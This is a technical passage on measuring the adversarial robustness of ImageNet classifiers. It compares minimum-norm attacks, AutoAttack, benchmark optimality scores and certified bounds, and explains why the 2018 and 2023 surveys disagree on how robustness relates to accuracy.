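| Auto-PGD, logit ratio, nine targets | 27.7% |
| FAB, nine targets | 28.4% |
| Square Attack | 46.8% |
| AutoAttack | 27.6% |

Targeting each of the nine most likely wrong labels in turn lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. Combining all four attacks lowered it by only 0.1 point more than the best single attack did. The original evaluation may have used different images, so part of the difference between its result and AutoAttack's could be sampling error.

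### Attacks that search for the minimum

The Carlini-Wagner attack needs a separate penalty weight for every image. On handwritten digits, the best weight ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, as Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found. Their attack, DDN, has no such weight:

1. Start from the original image with a trial norm ε of 1, on the 0 to 1 scale.
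2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, scale it to a chosen length and add it to the perturbation.
3. If the image from the previous round has a wrong label, multiply ε by 1 − γ. If it still has the correct label, multiply ε by 1 + γ.
4. Rescale the whole perturbation to norm ε and clip the pixel values to the valid range.
5. Repeat for a set number of rounds and return the smallest perturbation that changed the label.

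Suppose the boundary is flat and 0.2 away from the original image, and γ is 0.05. The first round raises ε to 1.05, far beyond the boundary, because the original image is classified correctly. The next rounds each shrink ε by 5%. After 20 rounds ε is 0.40, still twice the true distance, even though every gradient pointed straight at the boundary. After 33 rounds it is 0.203. From then on the image alternates between the two sides of the boundary, and each pair of rounds lowers ε by 0.25%.

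DDN is still much faster than the Carlini-Wagner attack. In tests by Rony and colleagues, DDN took under 10 minutes to attack 1,000 ImageNet photographs, while Carlini-Wagner took more than 35 hours. DDN also got better results when any wrong label counted as a success.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduced FMN, which removes the slow start by setting the initial ε from the first-order distance. In the example, this would be exactly 0.2. FMN also reduces γ during the run so the swings across the boundary die out. Like the Carlini-Wagner attack, it uses the difference between logits instead of cross-entropy. DDN always rescales the perturbation to norm ε, while FMN only prevents the norm from exceeding ε, which lets it work under the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms as well as ℓ2.

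FAB and the Brendel-Bethge attack search along the decision boundary. Like DeepFool, FAB treats the boundary near the current point as flat, but it continues to search for points closer to the original image after the label has changed. It needs no step size, and multiplying the logits by a constant does not affect it. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the full version would need the gradient of every logit at every step, so AutoAttack runs it on one target label at a time.

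Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, introduced the Brendel-Bethge attack and reported that gradient masking affects it less than it affects other gradient-based attacks. The attack starts from a picture that the network already mislabels and follows the decision boundary towards the original photograph. According to Pintor and colleagues, the attack converges in relatively few steps, but each step involves an optimisation problem that takes a fair amount of computation.

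### The best result from a pool of attacks

Each of these attacks outperformed its predecessors in the paper that introduced it, but the papers used different networks, code and computing budgets. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions. It allowed each implementation at most 2,000 queries per image, counting every prediction and every gradient computation as one query. Its ImageNet tests used 5,000 photographs and four networks, including one ResNet-50 with standard training.

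Nobody knows the true minimum, so they compare each attack with the smallest perturbation that any attack in the pool found for each image. Let ε₀ be the budget at which this best-of-pool robustness-perturbation curve reaches zero. An attack's optimality is

(clean accuracy × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area under the best curve),

with both areas measured from a budget of zero to ε₀.

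Suppose a network labels four images correctly, and the pool's smallest distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Then ε₀ is 0.4 and the best curve has an area of 0.25, the mean distance. An attack that finds 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 has an area of 0.275, because the area is measured only up to ε₀, so the last image counts as 0.4. Its optimality is (0.4 − 0.275)/(0.4 − 0.25), or 83%. It would get the same score if the last distance were 6 instead of 0.6.

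On ImageNet, DDN ranked first under the ℓ2 norm, and Auto-PGD with several target labels ranked first under the ℓ∞ norm, with an optimality of 99.2%. An attack's implementation could matter more than the choice of attack. One library's version of untargeted Auto-PGD reached 95.9% optimality under the ℓ2 norm, while the original version reached only 36.2%. The two versions use different losses by default, but they performed about equally on CIFAR-10, so the loss may not fully explain the gap.

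Cinà and colleagues also found that on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 norm, DeepFool, the source of many published ImageNet distances, reached only 41% in one library and 32% in another. One version of the Brendel-Bethge attack caused misclassification on only 38% of the CIFAR-10 images, even with no limit on perturbation size. This low rate seems to be due more to the implementation or the query limit than to the method.

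An optimality of 98% can correspond to distances that are on average about 16% larger than the best ones. This happens if accuracy falls exponentially with the budget, as Maho and colleagues found. The most distant of about 4,000 correctly labelled images is then almost nine times as far away as the average one, so the areas in the formula are small compared with clean accuracy × ε₀. The best distances may themselves be larger than the true minimum, for instance if all the attacks in the pool share a weakness.

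### Ensembles with a fixed number of queries

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues combined several attacks and kept the smallest perturbation for each image, because no single attack in the pool was best on every image. They divided a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries among the attacks by starting each at zero and repeatedly giving more to whichever attack raised average optimality most per query. They chose the combinations on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet.

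Under the ℓ2 norm, the ensemble with 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on 12 of the 13 networks. This comparison is slightly unfair to AutoAttack, which tests only one perturbation budget per run. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve is convex, these lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look weaker than it is.

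The ensemble also matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks at the standard ℓ2 budgets, which require no interpolation. On one ImageNet network with a budget of 3.0, AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly labelled, the 4,000-query ensemble 16.8% and the 12,000-query ensemble 15.5%. At the standard ℓ∞ budgets, however, even the largest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 networks.

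The ranking of the ten ImageNet models changed with the ℓ∞ budget, so Scionis and colleagues also rank models by the area under the whole curve. They express this area as a percentage of the area for a hypothetical model whose distance for each image is the largest in the group. Three networks by Singh and colleagues came near the top under all the norms. Another network scored 74% under ℓ∞ but only 41% under ℓ2, so the ranking by area still depends on the norm.

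### ℓ1 attacks on a ResNet and a transformer

The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. In October 2026, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, attacked standard ImageNet models with an ℓ1 budget of 20 on the 0 to 1 scale. For a 224-pixel image, this is an average change of 0.03 grey levels per value. ℓ1 attacks usually make a few large changes, so they also tried limiting the change to any single value. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that each attack caused the model to misclassify.

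| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auto-PGD | 89.0% | 63.5% |
| SLIDE | 86.3% | 71.1% |
| FMN | 89.7% | 76.0% |
| Auto-PGD, at most 4 levels per value | 85.0% | 67.3% |

The first three attacks give nearly the same result on ResNet-50, but their results differ by 12.5 points on ViT-B/16. The transformer appears 25.5 points more robust than the ResNet under Auto-PGD but only 13.7 points more robust under FMN, so almost half of its apparent advantage disappears with the better attack.

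Auto-PGD also did better on ViT-B/16 with the extra limit than without it. The unrestricted attack could have used any perturbation that satisfies the limit, so it must have missed some that work. Shirian and colleagues likewise attribute such cases to the search and not to any real advantage of a stricter limit.

The last row of the table also gives an upper bound in the units of the earlier surveys. These perturbations have an ℓ2 norm of at most √(20 × 4/255), or 0.56, because the square of the ℓ2 norm can't exceed the ℓ1 norm times the ℓ∞ norm. For a 224 × 224 image, this is an RMS distortion of at most 0.37 grey levels. Perturbations within this bound caused ResNet-50 to misclassify 85% of the images it had labelled correctly, and ViT-B/16 to misclassify 67%.

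### AutoAttack on 118 models

Most large studies with AutoAttack cover networks trained to resist perturbations. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) ran it on 118 models, most of them without such training, at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 grey level. The models came from BrainScore, a library that compares networks with biological vision and scores them on "engineering" benchmarks. These include accuracy on ImageNet, accuracy on blurred or noisy photographs, and tests of whether a network relies on shape or texture.

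A model's average engineering score explained at most 27% of the variance in robust accuracy (a correlation of about 0.5), and the relationship was statistically significant only at the two smaller budgets. In a version published in January 2026 with 144 models, Hoak and colleagues found that the score explained 19.4% of the variance at 0.25 levels, 7.4% at 0.5 and 2.3% at 1 level, where the relationship was again not significant.

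Both versions show the correlation with ImageNet accuracy itself only as a colour in a chart. The 2026 text describes strong positive correlations for nearly all engineering benchmarks at the smallest budget, and most of these correlations weaken as the budget grows. Some of this pattern follows from the definition of robust accuracy, which approaches clean accuracy as the budget approaches zero. The few adversarially trained models in the set may also weaken the correlation at larger budgets, because they usually have high robust accuracy but only moderate clean accuracy.

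Gradient masking also led Hoak and colleagues to drop seven models from the study, because AutoAttack couldn't run on them. The first layers of these models imitate the brain's early visual cortex. Hoak and colleagues suggest that earlier reports may have overestimated the models' robustness.

### Certified lower bounds

Better attacks can only lower the upper bound on the true minimum. Even if one network's measured distances are all smaller than another's, its true distances may not be, because the attack may have missed smaller perturbations for the other network. Proving which network has smaller true distances requires a lower bound for at least one of them.

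The two bounds nearly meet for one network trained on handwritten digits to be provably robust. Croce and Hein report that, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale, a proof guarantees at least 93.32% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack lowers the network's accuracy to 93.96%. The true robust accuracy therefore lies within a range of 0.64 points.

For ImageNet, randomised smoothing gives lower bounds for a classifier that takes a vote among the labels of many noisy copies of an image. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability p above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

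σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the outcome. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability, so a p of 97.7% gives 2. With σ = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, the certified distance is then 0.5.

The number of copies limits how large this distance can be, because p is estimated from them. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 99.3%. The certified distance is then 0.62, even if the boundary is much farther away. With 100,000 copies, it would be 0.95.

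Shao and colleagues certified accuracies of 26.8% for a ResNet-50 and 39.7% for a ViT-S/16 at an ℓ2 norm of 0.5. These are low compared with the accuracies measured by attacking adversarially trained networks. For example, one of Singh and colleagues' networks kept 31.3% accuracy against the largest ensemble at an ℓ2 norm of 3.0, six times as large, though a stronger attack could lower that figure.

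The gap is wide even for the smoothed classifiers. If they are as accurate without an attack as the two networks were on images with noise added and then removed, true robust accuracy at a norm of 0.5 lies between 26.8% and 47.8% for the ResNet and between 39.7% and 64.8% for the transformer. Attacks on the smoothed classifiers could lower these upper limits, but noise makes the gradients less reliable. For networks with random components, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each step. They leave out FAB because its perturbations end so close to the boundary that a small random variation can restore the correct label.

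## Why the 2018 and 2023 surveys point in opposite directions

The 2023 list includes VGG, Inception, ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet models, five of the seven families in the 2018 survey. The two missing families, AlexNet and NASNet, are at opposite ends of the frontier that Su and colleagues fitted. Under the ℓ∞ law from *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, distances fall by a factor of 2.3 as accuracy rises from 71.5% (VGG-16) to 82.7% (NASNet). Linsley and colleagues found that distances rise with accuracy over a range that includes both of these values.

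### Units and input size

The 2018 survey divided each ℓ2 norm by the number of pixels, which favours small inputs. The 2023 survey averaged ℓ2 norms without dividing them, which favours large ones. RMS distortion lies between the two because it divides by the square root of the number of values.

The code released as *Adversarial Survey* makes it possible to convert the 2018 results. It lists each network's input size, measures the ordinary ℓ2 norm (not its square), and uses pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5, so distances are the same as on the 0 to 1 scale. The main ℓ2 law is too coarsely rounded to use, because its two-digit coefficients are consistent with a fall per pixel of anywhere from 4-fold to 33-fold. The law for the 327 photographs that every network labelled correctly gives its coefficients to one more digit, which narrows the range to between 6.0-fold and 7.0-fold. The table applies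 that law to the six frontier networks, assuming that each lies exactly on the fitted line and that the pixel count includes all three colour channels.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Input width | ℓ2 norm per pixel value (millionths) | RMS distortion (grey levels) | ℓ2 norm (0 to 1 scale) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 56.9% | 227 | 9.7 | 0.98 | 1.50 |
| VGG-19 | 71.1% | 224 | 6.1 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
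| VGG-16 | 71.5% | 224 | 6.0 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 77.8% | 299 | 3.8 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 80.4% | 299 | 2.6 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| NASNet | 82.7% | 331 | 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

From AlexNet to NASNet, the distance falls 3.0-fold as a plain ℓ2 norm, 4.4-fold as RMS distortion and 6.4-fold when the norm is divided by the number of pixel values. This division accounts for a factor of 2.1, or about 40% of the 6.4-fold fall on a logarithmic scale. The remaining 3.0-fold fall appears in all three measures.

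The choice of unit matters more for the four networks in the middle, whose families both surveys cover. From VGG-19 to Inception-ResNet-v2, the minimal perturbation falls by a factor of 2.3 when measured per pixel value, but only 1.3 when measured as a plain ℓ2 norm. ResNet-v2-152 has the largest ℓ2 norm of the four and is also more accurate than both VGG networks, so the VGG networks would not be on the accuracy-robustness frontier in that unit.

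EVA, the most accurate model in the 2023 survey, takes 336-pixel inputs, and this alone makes the ℓ2 norm of its perturbations 1.5 times that of a 224-pixel model. The 14 ordinary models that Maho and colleagues tested, all at 224 pixels, had perturbations ranging from 0.08 to 0.19 grey levels, a factor of 2.4. A factor of 1.5 is nearly half of that range on a logarithmic scale, so input size could have strengthened the 2023 correlation considerably if the more accurate models tended to take larger images.

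It is still not the main reason for the disagreement, because the surveys also disagree under the ℓ∞ norm, which does not sum over pixels. Under the 2018 law, the ℓ∞ distance falls 3.4-fold from AlexNet to NASNet, while Linsley and colleagues describe their ℓ∞ distance as increasing with accuracy.

### AlexNet and the years after it

AlexNet has an unusually large influence on the 2018 line. The horizontal axis of the fit is the logarithm of the error, and AlexNet accounts for 52% of the six points' total squared deviation from their mean along that axis. If AlexNet's measured distance had been 10% higher, the fitted line would have been about 7% higher at that point.

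AlexNet's absence hardly affects the 2023 result. If Linsley and colleagues had included it and found it to be the least accurate but most perturbation-tolerant of their models, the rank correlation would have dropped only from 0.70 to 0.68.

The two surveys could both be right if distances fell after AlexNet and later recovered. The benchmark by Maho and colleagues can test this because it used one strong attack and one input size for networks from the whole period. The table leaves out the two models trained on adversarial examples.

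| Group | Models | Mean half-distortion (grey levels) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 0.19 |
| Designs from 2014 to 2018, without timm's ResNet-50 | VGG16, ResNet-50 (torchvision), DualPathNetwork 68b, MobileNetV2, SE-ResNeXt-50 | 0.10 |
| Designs or training recipes from 2019 onwards | MixNet-L, CSPResNeXt-50, RegNetY, ReXNet, three EfficientNets, ResNet-50 (timm) | 0.15 |

The distance halved after AlexNet and then recovered to about three quarters of AlexNet's value. Three of the eight later models are EfficientNets, but the mean is still 0.14 if only the ordinary EfficientNet is kept. The 2018 survey ended near the low point, with networks from 2017, and the 2023 survey's oldest family, VGG, is also near it. A fitted line would therefore slope downwards over the first survey's period and upwards over the second's.

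Transformers fit this pattern too. Benz and colleagues found that a pretrained ViT-B/16 needed perturbations 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as an ordinary ResNet-50 did. Multiplying torchvision's 0.10 by that ratio gives 0.13 to 0.15 levels, about the same as the later convolutional networks and still below AlexNet. The conversion is rough because one study reports means and the other medians.

The recovery is only about 1.5-fold, and the groups are small. The dip also doesn't explain why the 2018 frontier keeps falling after VGG. The frontier's fitted RMS distortion drops 2.7-fold from VGG-16 to NASNet, while in the benchmark VGG-16 is among the most fragile networks and most later ones are less fragile.

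### A frontier against a correlation

Part of that difference comes from the surveys' choice of statistic. The 2018 survey's line follows only the six frontier networks, so it had to slope downwards, while the 2023 survey computed a rank correlation over all its models.

The published frontier limits what a rank correlation over all 18 networks could have been. Each of the other 12 must be both less accurate and less robust than at least one frontier network. The most extreme orderings that satisfy this condition give correlations of −0.94 and +0.40, so the 2018 frontier is compatible with a strong negative trend, no trend, or a moderate positive one.

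Other details in the paper narrow the range only a little. NASNet was the most vulnerable network in attacks towards the least likely label. If that means the most vulnerable of all 18, and the same holds for random targets, the upper limit on the correlation drops to +0.17. But MobileNet-0.50, one of the least accurate networks, was among the most vulnerable on every measure, which pushes the correlation upwards. The 2018 survey may therefore have had a negative overall trend, but the fitted law is not evidence of how steep it was.

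### Random labels against the nearest one

The 2018 laws describe attacks towards a random or least likely label, while the 2023 attacks could end in any wrong label. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reported a ratio of random-target to second-choice distances of 2.1 for Inception-v3 and 3.1 for ResNet-50, so the choice of target can change a comparison between two networks by a factor of about 1.5. This factor is smaller than the 2.7-fold fall from VGG-16 to NASNet.

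The 2018 team may already have the measurements needed to settle this. The example commands in *Adversarial Survey* attack each photograph towards three targets: a random label, the least likely label and the label the network ranks second. The paper reports results for the first two but not the third, which would give the distance closest to an untargeted one.

### Attacks that fall short by different amounts

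An attack that overestimated every network's distance by the same factor would not change the direction of the trend. The three-step attack of 2023 could create a false rise only if it overestimated the distance by a larger factor for the more accurate networks.

Brendel and colleagues measured a similar effect in 2017. The distances from their fixed-direction attack were 2.4 times DeepFool's for VGG-19, 3.7 times for ResNet-50 and 4.2 times for Inception-v3, so the overestimate grew with accuracy. A three-step attack is only slightly more flexible, since its first step follows the gradient at the original photograph and only the other two can change direction.

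Shao and colleagues' results suggest that newer networks can have the same effect even on a 40-step attack. They measured robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of a quarter of a grey level, with projected gradient descent and then with AutoAttack. If accuracy falls exponentially with the budget, as Maho and colleagues found for RMS distortion, each result implies a median distance for the images the network labels correctly.

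| Model | Clean accuracy | Implied median, projected gradient descent (grey levels) | Implied median, AutoAttack (grey levels) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 0.18 | 0.12 | 1.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 0.40 | 0.27 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6% | 0.17 | 0.10 | 1.7 |
| Swin-S | 81.8% | 0.25 | 0.08 | 3.3 |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 82.2% | 0.32 | 0.13 | 2.5 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7% | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.5 |

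Under projected gradient descent, the three most accurate models all have larger minimal perturbations than VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Under AutoAttack they lose that advantage, and Swin-S becomes the most fragile of the six models. So the choice of attack alone can turn a flat or falling trend into a rising one.

This bias doesn't affect every newer network. The plain ViT-B/16 has the same ratio as VGG-16 and keeps its lead under both attacks. For adversarially trained networks, Bai and colleagues found the opposite bias. Their DeiT-S led ResNet-50 by 5.3 points under a five-step attack and by 9.1 points under AutoAttack, so the short attack understated the newer design's lead.

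Stronger attacks also fall short by different amounts on different models. Scionis and colleagues measured AutoAttack's optimality under the ℓ2 norm at 96.8% and 97.6% on two ImageNet networks from 2020, but between 95.5% and 96.0% on three from 2023 by Singh and colleagues. Serre Lab, the group behind the 2023 survey, has put plots online whose error bars don't account for this problem. The bars show the standard error for each model, which reflects variation between photographs, so they would not get longer if an attack consistently missed the nearest misclassified image for one model.

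A weak attack probably did not cause the decline in the 2018 survey. Su and colleagues used far longer searches, and if those searches did worse on newer networks, the true decline was steeper than measured.

### What else changed as accuracy rose

In 2018, more accurate models differed from less accurate ones mostly in architecture. Fourteen of the 18 accuracies that Su and colleagues list come from TensorFlow-Slim, a library of trained models from 2017. The 2023 survey used weights from timm, and the code Linsley and colleagues released specifies a version from the 0.8 series. By then, stronger augmentation and pretraining on larger datasets had also made models more accurate.

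These changes can increase distances on their own. The better recipe for ResNet-50 increased them by a factor of 1.5 in the benchmark by Maho and colleagues, and ImageNet-21K pretraining increased them by a factor of 1.15 to 1.4 for ViT-B/16 in Benz and colleagues' tests. If the two effects multiplied, the combined factor would be 1.7 to 2.1, somewhat more than the whole recovery since the 2014 to 2018 designs. However, extra data did not increase distances for ResNets.

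The mix of architectures changed as well, and its share of the 2023 correlation has an upper limit. Linsley and colleagues report a t statistic of 9.12 for the difference in tolerance between their 123 transformers and 127 convolutional networks. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between tolerance and being a transformer. If accuracy and tolerance were unrelated within each type, the overall correlation would be 0.5 times the correlation between accuracy and being a transformer, so it could not exceed 0.5. The observed value is 0.70. Even if transformers were clearly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.5 there too, the correlation between accuracy and tolerance after allowing for architecture would still be about 0.6. (These formulas are for ordinary correlations and hold only approximately for ranks.)

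Measured distances in the 2023 survey therefore rose with accuracy within at least one of the two types. In the 2018 survey, ℓ∞ distances also rose slightly with accuracy within three of the families. The surveys differ mainly in comparisons between families. Separate correlations for each of the 28 timm families, with input size held constant, would show how much of the 2023 trend remains within families, but the 2023 paper reports only the pooled figure and the comparison between transformers and convolutional networks.

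The 2023 averages also appear to include misclassified photographs, with distances of nearly zero, while the 2018 averages left them out. A rise in accuracy from 70% to 90% would then increase the 2023 average by a factor of 1.3 even if the distances for correctly classified images stayed the same.

### Does EVA rival adversarially trained networks?

Each of these effects is much too small to support the claim that EVA's tolerance "rivaled" that of adversarially trained ResNet-50s. In the benchmark by Maho and colleagues, adversarial training raised ResNet-50's half-distortion about 25-fold, from 0.10 to 2.56 grey levels.

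The network that EVA matched may have been less robust than that one. EVA was 22 points more accurate, which puts the matched network's accuracy at about 68%. Klabunde and colleagues' ResNet-50s had accuracies of 70.4% and 62.8% after training with ℓ2 budgets of 1 and 3, which suggests that the matched network's training was equivalent to a budget between the two. Even their network with a budget of 0.25 had an estimated half-distortion about 11 times that of the standard ResNet-50. EVA's half-distortion would therefore have to be at least 11 times that of a standard ResNet-50, and perhaps as much as 25 times.

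The known effects supply only part of this:

| Possible reason for EVA's large average | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| Advantage of a pretrained ViT-B/16 over an ordinary ResNet-50 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Input width of 336 pixels instead of 224 | 1.5 |
| More correctly labelled photographs than the robust network, if errors count as zero | 1.3 |
| An attack that overestimates EVA's distance more than the robust network's | 1 to 2 |

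The last factor is the ratio of two overestimates from earlier results. Projected gradient descent overestimated Swin-S's distance by a factor of 3.3. Bai and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 38.7% robust accuracy against a five-step attack and 26.4% against AutoAttack, which implies an overestimate by a factor of about 1.7. Dividing 3.3 by 1.7 gives about 2. However, EVA is a plain transformer, and the overestimate for plain transformers was only about 1.5, so the last factor may be close to 1.

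Multiplying the four factors gives between 2.5 and 6. That leaves a factor of at least 1.9, and possibly as much as 10, to be explained by EVA's greater size and additional pretraining data. Differences in pixel scale could also explain this remaining factor, since normalising the input makes every distance about 4.4 times as large. If Linsley and colleagues measured EVA's distances after normalisation and the robust network's before it, their claim could hold without EVA being unusually robust.

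Tests at a fixed budget make the claim look unlikely under the ℓ∞ norm. At 4 grey levels, the standard networks tested by Bai and colleagues scored zero, while their adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 26.4%. Replacing ReLU in the ResNet-50 with GELU, a smoother function used in transformers, raised its score to 35.5%.

If accuracy falls exponentially with perturbation size, EVA, which starts at 89.6% accuracy, would need a median distance of about 2.3 grey levels to still classify 26.4% of all images correctly at 4 levels. Under AutoAttack, the median for Shao and colleagues' ViT-B/16 was 0.27 levels, about an eighth of that. Their most robust model without adversarial training, a ViT-B/16 with sharpness-aware training, reached about 0.7 levels, roughly a third of what EVA would need. EVA is much larger than either model and might do better. It is not among AttackBench's four ImageNet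 networks or the ten that Scionis and colleagues studied. Running AutoAttack on EVA at 4 grey levels would test the claim directly.
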